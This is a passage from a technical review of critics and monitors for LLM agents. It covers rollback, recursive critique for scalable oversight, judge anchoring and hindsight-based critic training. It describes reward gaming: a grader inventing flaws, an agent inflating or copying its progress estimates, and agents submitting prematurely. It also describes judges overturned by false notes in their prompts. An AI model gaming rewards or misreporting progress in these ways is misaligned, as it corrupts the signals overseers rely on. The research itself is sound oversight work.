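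|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Critic feedback | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Memory-based guidance | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |

Reflection gained only 1.0 point on average in live runs, even though a trained monitor chose when to use it. It did much better after finished ALFWorld runs, when the monitor could compare all the steps and go back to the best one. Memory-based guidance uses the same model but gained 6.2 points on average in live runs. It gives the model notes on which mistakes to look for and also names a specific next action, so the comparison doesn't show whether the notes or the named action helps more.

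Letting the monitor also choose among the mechanisms did not reliably improve on memory-based guidance. Most developers would therefore do better to develop one good correction than to build a system that selects among several.

### What the method costs

Most of the tokens used in an intervention go to the extra steps the agent takes after the message. On AppWorld, a reflection by Gemma took about 2,300 tokens, or 4% of the intervention's total, and memory-based guidance took about 3,600, or 5%.

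The uncertainty measures take little extra computation only with the right software. P(True) needs another pass over the context, about 7,600 tokens for Gemma, which roughly doubles what the model processes at each step. If the system keeps the processed context in memory, the extra processing falls to 33 tokens. Most of the measures also need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Stated confidence is a poor substitute. Gemma's was 1.0 in 86% of its steps, and a monitor that used stated confidence alone gained at most about a third as much on AppWorld.

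Collecting the training data takes far more resources than any other part of the method. The 82,000 continuations average nearly 14,000 for each pair of benchmark and agent. A developer who had already chosen one mechanism would need about a quarter of that, or 3,400, which is still far more than the few hundred runs of a pilot test. The learned relation may also change with a new model or a new kind of task. The method makes sense for an agent that does similar work thousands of times, but a simple repetition rule and a pilot test are more realistic for a smaller project.

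### Undo, restart or stop

A message leaves everything the agent has done in place. Other corrections change more and need more preparation.

| Correction | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Room in the context | A sound run changes course |
| Undone step | A saved state of the conversation and the environment | Effects outside the saved state remain |
| Stronger model's action | Access to that model | The first model can't continue the new approach |
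| Restart | A reset and enough remaining budget | Good work is lost |
| Stop | A forecast of failure or a sign of success | A run that would have succeeded ends early |

The benefit of restarting depends heavily on timing. In a calculation by Shen and colleagues, restarting their coding agent once a fresh start had become clearly better than continuing raised expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 0.07, and restarting where one of four language-model judges had marked an error lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. The calculation is biased toward the first policy because it assumes that no successful run would restart under it.

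*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses a cap like the one in VoS to limit the share of successful runs that the system may wrongly abort, then tries to catch as many failing runs as possible. It also extracts partial progress from the stopped run for the next attempt to use. *StopLoss* (2026) trains its forecast on final outcomes and short stretches of recent steps, so it doesn't need to test intermediate patches.

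Success can also be a reason to stop. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures when a coding agent's patch is first correct and cites evidence that later edits can break a correct fix. A live critic usually doesn't have the hidden tests that would show when the patch first became correct.

### What a rollback needs

To undo a step, the system must restore the conversation and the environment to the same moment. Restoring only the conversation leaves edits in the files that the agent has no record of, while restoring only the files leaves it with a record of edits that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both and adds a message about what happened in the abandoned attempt, so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

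Ordinary rewind functions restore less than users may expect. The one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, undoes direct file edits but not changes made by shell commands. In the calendar example, it would undo the five edits to the time-zone function but not a script that rewrote the event database. The one in ADK, Google's kit for building agents, restores the session state but leaves the developer to restore any outside system.

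A fuller method saves the agent's entire container. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes checkpoints that include running programs and the browser's memory. Restoring a checkpoint closes open network connections, and outside services may have changed since it was saved, so the run may still go differently. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, therefore checks tool outputs, database values and digital fingerprints of the state before it lets the agent continue.

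Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken outside the system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally requires that every outside operation o since the checkpoint have an inverse operation o⁻¹ that restores the earlier state. Deleting a newly created calendar event may be such an inverse. A sent email has none, because the recipient has a copy and may have read it. The agent can send a correction as a form of compensation, but this doesn't remove the first email.

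A rollback can erase the agent's record that it sent an email, and the agent may then send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems repeating other irreversible actions after a restart. It found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. One remedy is to keep a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, ACRFence, that consults such a log when it restores a state, but notes that somebody must first identify which actions are irreversible.

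### Scoring an action before it happens

The critic has to intervene before the agent takes an irreversible action. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model for the agent and for a critic that estimates whether a proposed action will advance the task. After each finished run, the model reads the whole trajectory five times and labels every action as productive or unproductive by majority vote. The system stores these labels with the critic's original confidence. Before a new action, it shows the critic the two most similar productive actions and the two most similar unproductive ones from the stored runs.

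The stored examples give the critic hindsight before the current run ends. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, they reduced the expected calibration error of a GPT-5.4 critic from 0.32 to 0.18, so its confidence became much more realistic. The critic became only slightly better at telling good actions from bad, with AUROC rising from 0.67 to 0.70. The examples took up about 640 of the 2,060 tokens in each prompt.

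Zeng and colleagues also had the agent reconsider the quarter of its actions that the critic trusted least. The share of correct actions rose from 18.3% to 23.4%. It reached 19.7% when they chose the actions at random, and 23.6% when they used the known answers to choose wrong ones. More than four fifths of the original actions were wrong by this measure, so reconsidering could make few correct actions wrong. The test replaced actions in recorded runs without letting those runs continue, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have completed more tasks.

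## Critiquing the critique

A critic can be wrong. Saeidi and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1 critic that rejected most of an agent's correct actions. A second critic can check each critique before the agent sees it, then accept it, amend it, or reject it so that the agent continues uninterrupted. Suppose the first critic in the calendar task reports that the time-zone function returns the wrong offset. The second critic could print the function's output, find +5:30, and either reject the critique or correct the diagnosis.

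*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a method for training models to check solutions step by step, in which a model re-examines each part of an earlier check, then merges the original check and the re-examination into one amended version. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), two GPT-5 critics vote on each subtask, and a smaller model merges their objections. In Anthropic's application builder, a person critiqued the evaluator by reading its logs and rewriting its prompt.

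### Is a critique easier to judge than to write?

People commonly assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) proposes that checking a critique should likewise be easier than writing it, and that the same should hold for critiques of critiques and at every higher level. If so, people who can't judge an AI's work directly might still be able to judge its critiques.

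In the experiments, a critic reads two answers to an exam question and gives its own answer with reasons. A second-level critic reads two such critiques along with the original answers, then answers the question again. One second-level judgment takes about as much effort as five answers, so the researchers compared it with majority votes of equal effort.

The first experiment used only people. Thirty-two graduates took five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level.

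| Test | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote of equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level in every test. Second-level critics were also more confident than people who answered directly, and they took less time in four of the five tests. But the last column shows that, outside mathematics, critiques of critiques beat the best vote by about one question or less, which weakens the case for the extra level. A third level, tested on English and mathematics, did better, with leads of 3.9 and 2.6 points. People at higher levels also had more material to read, so their accuracy may come from the extra information rather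 than an easier task.

In the second experiment, the same people judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models on harder questions, which the models answered better than the people did.

| Test and model | People alone | Judging the model's answers | Judging its critiques | Judging its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
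| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model output they were judging, which is encouraging for oversight. But most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Moving from answers to critiques changed accuracy by between −3.1 and +7.8 points, and moving from critiques to critiques of critiques lowered it in three of four cases.

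The hypothesis had the least support when models did all the judging. In most settings, critiques at any level gave little or no improvement over the original answers. Wen and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly less than 70% of the time. On three sets of such questions, a first critique raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B by 1.8 to 15.2 points. A second-level critique then changed accuracy by −5.3 to +0.8 points, lowering it in four of six cases.

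Shared mistakes were the main obstacle. When both answers were wrong, Qwen's critique reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and when both critiques were wrong, the critique of those critiques reached it 1.6% of the time. For Gemma, the rates were 13.6% and 4.8%.

These were multiple-choice exam questions, not long agent runs, and the models were small and are now old. A critic of an unfinished run has no list of options to choose from, and it may have to gather evidence before it can judge.

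### Checking alarms in proofs and agent runs

A later test supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a checker to rate whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the grader's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

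The training reward included the checker's approval, so the checker's ratings may overstate the improvement. More truthful explanations would still matter for an agent even if the verdicts stayed the same, because a fluent but wrong diagnosis can make recovery less likely.

The checker can't find flaws that the grader missed, because its instructions are to accept a report of no flaws even when the proof has obvious errors. To catch more flaws, Shao and colleagues generate many independent reviews of each proof. If a review reports flaws, they accept it only when most of several checks confirm those flaws. They observe that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

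The closest test on agent work was less encouraging. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) had models with tools judge finished agent runs, then added a false note to the prompt claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts after seeing the note. A second pass, meant as a remedy, audited each verdict of failure and overturned any that cited no specific observed failure, but this only reduced the share to 16%.

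The second pass had no tools, so it could check whether a verdict cited evidence but couldn't check that evidence against the files or database. It also never examined verdicts of success. The result is therefore evidence against rereading the critique, but not against adding a second critic that can run its own tests.

### What a second critic gains and loses

Suppose a critic checks an agent's work at 100 points, and the work is faulty at 30 of them. If the critic flags 80% of the faulty points and 20% of the sound ones, it raises 24 correct alarms and 14 false ones, so about 63% of its alarms are correct.

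A second critic with the same error rates reviews only the first critic's alarms, and the agent sees only the ones the second critic confirms. If the two critics' errors are independent, the second confirms 80% of the 24 correct alarms and 20% of the 14 false ones.

| Arrangement | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 24 | 14 | 63% | 80% |
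| Independent second critic confirms | 19.2 | 2.8 | 87% | 64% |
| Second critic copies half the verdicts | 21.6 | 8.4 | 72% | 72% |
| Second critic repeats every mistake | 24 | 14 | 63% | 80% |
| Either independent critic can raise an alarm | 28.8 | 25.2 | 53% | 96% |

Requiring a second critic to confirm each alarm makes alarms more trustworthy, but fewer faults are reported to the agent. If the second critic makes the same mistakes as the first, the extra call adds nothing. Letting either critic raise an alarm catches nearly every fault but interrupts the agent much more often.

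The better arrangement depends on what alarms do to the run. Let g be the average gain from a right alarm and h the average loss from a false one. The independent second critic gives up 4.8 right alarms and removes 11.2 false ones, so it helps if

11.2h > 4.8g, or h > 0.43g.

A third independent critic with the same rates would remove another 3.84 right alarms but only 2.24 false ones. Adding it helps only if the harm from a false alarm, h, is more than 1.7 times the gain from a right one, g. Each further critic raises that threshold fourfold, even before counting the compute for the extra call. Recoveries and disruptions in a pilot test can be used to roughly estimate g and h.

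### Making the second critic different

A different model is the obvious way to get different mistakes, but it provides less independence than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

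k / (1 + (k − 1) · 0.39),

which gives 2.2 for nine judges and 1.4 for two. It can never exceed about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while its best member alone reached 71.8%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that related models agree more often on wrong answers, as do more accurate models, so two leading models may share more mistakes than two weak ones. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the faults caught in two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both and by 37% to 46% when the models differed, which is a real but modest difference.

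Giving the second critic different evidence is probably more useful. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that a model often approved wrong mathematical solutions when it saw them alone, but could find the errors when it also saw a correct solution. They kept a critique for training only if its corrected solution passed another check. About 51% of critiques passed overall, and 27% on olympiad problems. The same model made that check without seeing the correct solution, so it could have approved some wrong corrections too.

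An agent's critic can supply something that a program can test, even though it has no correct solution to consult. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, and counts the critique as valid only if a verifier upholds it. In the calendar run, the witness for "the function is wrong" would be an input for which the function returns the wrong offset. The function is correct, so the critic couldn't produce one.

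Requiring a critic to support each alarm with a witness, such as an input that makes the program fail, also suppresses some correct alarms. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find inputs on which incorrect programs fail. The model's success rate rose from 40.6% to 62.7%, so it still found no valid counterexample for more than a third of the incorrect programs. A critic could send unproven concerns to the agent as questions to investigate.

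A program that can check the state directly may be a better final judge than another model. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of check on 120 runs by agents that operate desktop software. A hard-coded check matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and a language-model judge matched it on 95. The program read the application's exact state, while the model had to infer it from screenshots.

### Earlier verdicts as anchors

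Even a critic with its own evidence can defer to an earlier verdict. Brown and colleagues describe a case in which a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the run because a note said an expert had found the migration incomplete. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, such notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In most of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then overrode it.

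The note's wording mattered more than its presence. Asserting that the run contained a particular error influenced the judge far more than asking it to check for that error, and "definitely" influenced it more than "might". A verdict attributed to another language model had less influence than one attributed to an expert, but its influence was still substantial. A critic that reads its own earlier feedback at every stop may be influenced in the same way.

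Earlier scores can anchor later judgments too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that the text was a revision with a low earlier score. The earlier scores were random, yet seven models gave lower ratings when the note was included. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings by 0.7 points on average. The effect was weakest for code reviews, at 0.05 points on average across the models, so it may matter less for coding agents.

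Telling the critic to ignore earlier verdicts doesn't reliably work. In a test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning didn't reduce the overall shift in scores. Brown and colleagues had more success with a one-line instruction to reach an independent conclusion, which cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the instruction also cut helpful reversals: among cases the judge would have gotten wrong on its own, the share corrected by the note fell from 30% to 12%.

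A more promising approach is to control what the second critic sees and when. The second critic can examine the run and record its own verdict before reading the first critique, then compare the two. Earlier critiques can also pass on observations without conclusions. "The test returned 10:30 after all five edits" is useful at step 50, but "the time-zone function is definitely wrong" may keep the next critic from looking elsewhere. If an earlier conclusion has to stay in the context, the developer can phrase it as a question to check.

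### When to stop adding levels

Extra reviews of an agent's work soon bring smaller gains. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate critic reviewed finished command-line work and returned its findings for repair. One review raised average success from 56.8% to 62.7%. Two rounds reached 65.6% with about twice as many critic tokens, and four rounds reached 66.1%. Four critics in parallel reached 65.8%, at 19% lower total cost than four rounds. These critics reviewed the agent's work, not another critique, so the figures are only a rough guide to what critiquing the critique would add.

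Saeidi and colleagues allowed between two and five rounds of revision after an objection, and the best number also depended on how the agent responded to criticism. The simulation system described above stops after two rounds and marks the subtask as failed if the critics still object, which at least prevents an endless argument.

A reasonable rule is to add a level only if it has evidence, a tool or a model that the levels below it lack. The developer can then run the new level on stored critiques whose correctness is known, and count how many false alarms and how many correct alarms it removes. If losing the correct alarms outweighs removing the false ones at the estimated values of g and h, the developer should drop the level. No further level is needed when a program can settle the disputed claim. For example, once the calendar agent has printed +5:30, another model's opinion about what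 the function returns adds no useful evidence.

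## Training agents and critics to judge progress

During a run, a critic has to judge progress without seeing the ending. A developer can use finished runs to work out how well the agent was doing at each step, then train a model to reach the same judgment from the earlier steps alone. In the calendar run, the agent at step 16 might estimate that the task is 60% done. The full record shows that its edit was in the wrong function, so 20% would have been a better estimate. After enough such corrections, an agent could learn to give a patch little credit while its test still fails.

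Several methods use hindsight to judge an agent's actions. Liu and colleagues trained a small agent on scores that JEV gave its actions based on the whole run. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model's existing knowledge to turn a sparse final reward into denser training signals, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) compares the agent's current behavior with a distribution derived from hindsight. The methods differ mainly in where the hindsight comes from. The agent can reread its own run, the developer can rerun it from an earlier point, or a critic can learn from whether its advice led to a better attempt.

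### Judging the same run twice

Ma and colleagues have the agent itself produce the hindsight. Prompting alone lowered success in their pilot, so their method, RePro, trains the agent to estimate its progress.

With each action, the agent writes a completion estimate as a percentage. After the run, it reads a list of its actions and estimates, is told whether it succeeded, and writes a second estimate for every step. Before reinforcement learning, a warm-up teaches the agent this routine. DeepSeek-V4 writes hindsight estimates for a set of successful runs, and the agent learns to imitate those runs with these estimates replacing the original ones. During reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task eight times, and training reinforces the outputs that earned more than the average reward.

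The reward combines the outcome with several terms based on the estimates. Let n be the number of steps, eₜ the estimate made at step t during the run, and hₜ the hindsight estimate for the same step. Both estimates are between 0 and 1.

| Term | Amount | Most it can add to a run |
|---|---|---|
| Progress between steps | 0.1 · (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) at each step but the last | 0.1 |
| Agreement of the two estimates | (0.2/n) · (1 − \|hₜ − eₜ\|) at each step | 0.2 |
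| Correlation of the two series | 0.3 · their correlation | 0.3 |
| Valid format | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensible endpoints | −0.2 · e₁, and −0.2 · (1 − eₙ) if the run succeeded | 0 |

The first term is less generous than it looks. Suppose the hindsight estimates for a four-step run are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The differences add up to

(0.2 − 0) + (0.6 − 0.2) + (1 − 0.6) = 1 − 0 = 1.

Each middle estimate is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the first and last estimates. Estimates of 0, 0.7, 0.3 and 1 would give the same total. The agent therefore can't raise a run's total by inventing progress in the middle.

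The middle estimates can still shift credit between steps, though only slightly. Besides comparing whole runs, the training compares the rewards that followed when different attempts acted from the same observation, and it discounts later rewards by 5% per step. Without the discount, the differences from step t onward would also cancel down to hₙ − hₜ. With it, early progress counts slightly more, so the two series above total 0.094 and 0.095 when discounted from the first step. The current estimate, hₜ, has a larger effect. If the agent rates the same shopping page at 20% in one successful run and at 60% in another, the action that follows gets twice as much credit for progress in the first run, even if the two actions are identical.

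An agent that writes part of its own reward may learn to inflate its progress estimates. After a failure, it could gain a little by claiming that the last step had left the task 90% done. RePro's updates apply only to what the agent wrote during the run, not to the reassessment, so the incentive is indirect, but the same model produces both. The agent could gain more from the agreement and correlation terms. The reassessment prompt shows the agent its earlier estimates, and copying a rising series of them would earn the full 0.5 whether or not they were right.

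The outcome usually limits this. Ma and colleagues count a run as successful if its final reward is at least 9, while the other terms add at most 0.7. But when all eight attempts score the same, the agent's own estimates largely determine which attempt the training favors.

*ExecuCritic* (2026), a method for training models to write code, has a more explicit safeguard. It multiplies the critic's contribution by the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for the same problem, so a critic that ranks attempts no better than chance contributes nothing on average. This can't help when every attempt has the same test result, because there is no correlation to compute.

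### How much RePro gained

Ma and colleagues tested RePro on 256 tasks each from WebShop, ALFWorld and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The baseline agent had the same prompt for progress estimates and the same reinforcement learning, but no warm-up and no reward for its estimates. Another control added only a penalty for badly formatted answers. The table gives average success over ten checkpoints late in training.

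| Task and model | Baseline | With format penalty | RePro | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop: Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.2% | 63.2% | 76.1% | 9.0 |
| WebShop: Qwen2.5-3B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 79.7% | 11.6 |
| WebShop: Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% | 5.8 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.5% | 88.1% | 96.0% | 17.5 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 6.2 |
| Sokoban: Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 7.6 |

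RePro beat the baseline in every comparison, but on ALFWorld the format penalty alone produced more than half of the smaller model's gain and all of the larger one's. The WebShop results are stronger evidence for RePro. It averaged 76.2% over three training runs with the 1.5B model, compared with 65.8% for the baseline, and its results varied much less from run to run.

The ablations on WebShop help separate the effect of the warm-up from that of the rewards. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each version, which makes every version look better than it is.

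| Version | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.4% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| Warm-up only | 0.0% | 28.5% | 61.7% |
| Warm-up, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.0% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| RePro without warm-up | Unstable | Unstable | 80.1% |
| RePro | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84.4% |

The warm-up taught the format almost perfectly, but an agent trained on it alone performed badly. The two smaller models still needed the warm-up, because their training was unstable without it. Adding the hindsight rewards to the warm-up and ordinary training gained 4.7 to 6.6 points, or 12 to 17 of the 256 tasks. No ablation separates the progress term from the agreement and correlation terms, so it's unclear which of them produced the gain.

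### Do the estimates get better?

Nobody knows the true progress at each step of a WebShop run, so Ma and colleagues measured the gap between progress estimates in successful and failed runs, averaged over steps. For the baseline, the gap was 1.9 percentage points with the 1.5B model, 1.1 with the 3B model and zero with the 7B model. The 1.5B model's estimates rose with the step number, whatever the outcome. The 7B model's estimates hardly changed for at least half the steps in nearly every run.

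RePro's gaps were 6.4, 31.6 and 19.3 points. These gaps are much weaker evidence than they appear, because the paper compares the baseline's estimates *during* the run with RePro's estimates *after* it. The RePro agent already had the outcome, and its prompt stated that the last step of a successful run should be near 100%, so some separation was almost guaranteed. Evaluating the method for a live critic requires comparing both agents' estimates during the run, which the paper's analysis doesn't do.

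The trained agents didn't always report steady progress. The 3B model's hindsight estimates included a drop of more than 10 points in 31% of failed runs and almost none of the successful ones. But hindsight doesn't correct a misunderstanding. In one run, the agent had to buy a dress shirt, mistook a Henley T-shirt for one, and put its progress at 100%.

### Spending continuations where the critic is wrong

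Continuing a task repeatedly from an intermediate state gives more objective hindsight, but Shen and colleagues needed hundreds of continuations per run. In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict the chance of success and run a limited number of continuations where the results should correct the critic most.

The candidate states are the points where the agent compresses a long record into a summary and carries on from there. Suppose the critic gives such a state a chance of success v, and N continuations from it have finished. FOCUS first treats the critic's forecast as one extra observation:

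μ = (v + number of successes) / (N + 1).

It then estimates the critic's squared error as

E = (v − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)/(N + 2),

and gives the state the priority

[2E + (N − 1) · μ(1 − μ)] / (N + 1)³.

The first part of E is large when results contradict the critic, and the second is large when the chance of success is still uncertain. After one continuation, the priority is simply E/4:

| Critic's forecast | Result of the continuation | Priority |
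|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Failure | 0.077 |
| 0.50 | Failure | 0.031 |
| 0.95 | Success | 0.002 |

The next continuation therefore starts from the state where the critic was confident and wrong. The results serve as training targets for the critic and determine the agent's reward for each stretch of work, which is the change in the estimated chance of success between the start and end of that stretch. This applies the earlier definition of a step's contribution to a longer stretch.

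Jiang and colleagues compared FOCUS with GRPO, a common training method that makes several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tested VinePPO, which continues runs from intermediate states but has no learned critic. All three had the same limit on generated text at each training step.

| Test and model | Untrained | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO (90% interval) |
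|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a document collection: Qwen3.5-9B | 29.7% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 55.4% | 2.4 to 12.1 |
| Applying legal rules: Qwen3.5-9B | 45.9% | 52.4% | 49.4% | 56.5% | 0.6 to 7.7 |
| Finding the file to change: Qwen3.5-9B | 62.1% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 72.4% | −1.2 to 8.1 |
| Applying legal rules: Qwen3.5-27B | 73.4% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 76.3% | −1.2 to 5.3 |

The first two gains are fairly secure, but chance could explain the others. Choosing the right states to continue from mattered. On the legal tasks, choosing them at random gave 52.7%, about the same as GRPO. Another rule, which favors states likely to lead to both successes and failures, reached 55.9%, so FOCUS's formula may matter less than having some sensible rule.

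FOCUS also seems to have kept agents from submitting answers too early. Late in training, GRPO agents made far fewer tool calls and increasingly submitted an answer right after a summary, even when they still had statutes or code to read. The agents trained with FOCUS kept working. Jiang and colleagues suspect that rewarding whole runs easily reinforces premature submission.

The method requires states that the system can easily copy and resume. The agents in these tests mostly searched and read, so there was little to restore. An agent that edits files or changes a database would need the fuller checkpoints described earlier. FOCUS uses its critic only in training, so the tests don't show how well the critic's forecasts would work for interrupting live runs.

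### When the critic falls behind

A critic that gives written advice can learn from whether the advice helped. *No More Stale Feedback* describes a method for this, called ECHO, and argues that the critic has to keep learning as long as the agent does. Early in training, an agent may not know how to use the environment at all, so general hints help. Later, its mistakes are subtler, and the same hints are useless or distracting.

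In ECHO, the agent makes one attempt and receives a score. The critic reads the attempt and the score, then writes eight critiques, and the agent makes a new attempt with each. Training reinforces the agent's best new attempts and the critiques that raised the score most. The critic's reward for moving the score from s to s′ is

gain = ln[(1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′)].

Raising the score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, which encourages the critic to look for the last remaining faults. The gains from successive revisions add up to the gain from the first score to the last, as with RePro's progress term, but here the scores come from the benchmark rather than the model.

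The researchers tested two models on WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of science experiments) and a search task. In one version, they froze the critic and left everything else unchanged.

| Model and method | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: GRPO | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B: frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
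| Qwen3-4B: ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: GRPO | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 | 79.0 |

The average was about a point worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. Nearly all the harm came from ScienceWorld. In the other environments, the frozen critic usually helped a little, but less than a critic that kept learning.

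The comparison doesn't prove that the critic became stale, because the frozen critic apparently was never trained. A better test would train a critic for a while and then freeze it. Other evidence does point to staleness. On WebShop, the agent with the frozen critic did well early on and then improved more slowly. Diagnoses of failed runs and the learning critic's advice also changed during training. The share of critiques that named a precise error rose from 13% to 42% on WebShop and from 10% to 47% on ScienceWorld.

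Late in training on WebShop, a new attempt with a critique raised the average score by 7.5 points, compared with 0.2 points without one, which suggests that the advice helped beyond the effect of an extra attempt. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer to train than GRPO.

Training two models that depend on each other can be unstable. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how a poor reward model gives the agent noisy rewards, and a poor agent gives the reward model little to learn from. ECHO's outside score lessens this problem, but both models then depend on its accuracy. Because the critic sees that score and advises on a fresh attempt, it learns to review finished work rather than judge a run in progress.

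### Keeping the critic or absorbing its lessons

Once training is over, the developer can keep the critic at run time or rely on what the agent learned from it. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) keep the critic in Critique-Guided Improvement, the method they present in *The Lighthouse of Language*. At every step, the agent proposes five actions. A separate critic assesses whether each one is possible, useful and efficient, and suggests improvements. The agent then writes its final action.

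The critic learned from critiques by GPT-4, which could compare each action with an expert's solution. The table shows average scores on WebShop, ScienceWorld and the crafting game TextCraft for an agent built on Llama 3 8B.

| Critic at run time | Untrained agent | Agent trained on expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The agent itself | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained 8B critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

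Untrained self-critique made both agents worse. The trained critic helped both, and the untrained agent did almost as well with it as the trained one. This may be because the trained agent was bad at taking advice, as Yang and colleagues conclude, or because the critic was supplying much of the solution, as Opus did when Gandhi and colleagues let it write code.

Yang and colleagues then trained the agent on its own successful runs with critiques, including examples of how it had responded to them. After three rounds, the agent with its critic averaged 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an agent trained on its successful runs without a critic. The agent with the critic did better on ScienceWorld (78.4 against 41.4) and TextCraft (68 against 55) but scored two points lower on WebShop. The ScienceWorld result should be read with some caution because the paper describes 350 of its training tasks as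 coming from that benchmark's test set.

In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to make the critic unnecessary. One model acts as both agent and critic, with a different prompt for each role. When an attempt fails, the model writes a critique and tries again, and the critique earns a reward if the second attempt does better. The researchers then remove the critique from the record and train the model to produce the improved attempt without it.

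The danger is that the agent learns actions that make sense only after reading the critique. The method therefore weights each token of the improved attempt by

w = P(token | task) / P(token | task and critique).

If a token has a probability of 0.6 without the critique and 0.8 with it, its weight is 0.75. If the probability without the critique is 0.02 instead, the weight is 0.025 and the agent learns almost nothing from that token. The weights keep the agent from imitating blindly, but they also mostly limit it to learning corrections it could nearly have made by itself. Removing the weights lowered success by 2.5 points on ALFWorld and 3.0 on WebShop.

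Without any critique at run time, the trained agents averaged 57.0% with Qwen3-4B and 57.8% with Qwen3-8B across six agent benchmarks, compared with 49.2% and 52.8% for GRPO. An earlier method that also trains on critiques came within about a point of the trained agents' averages with both models.

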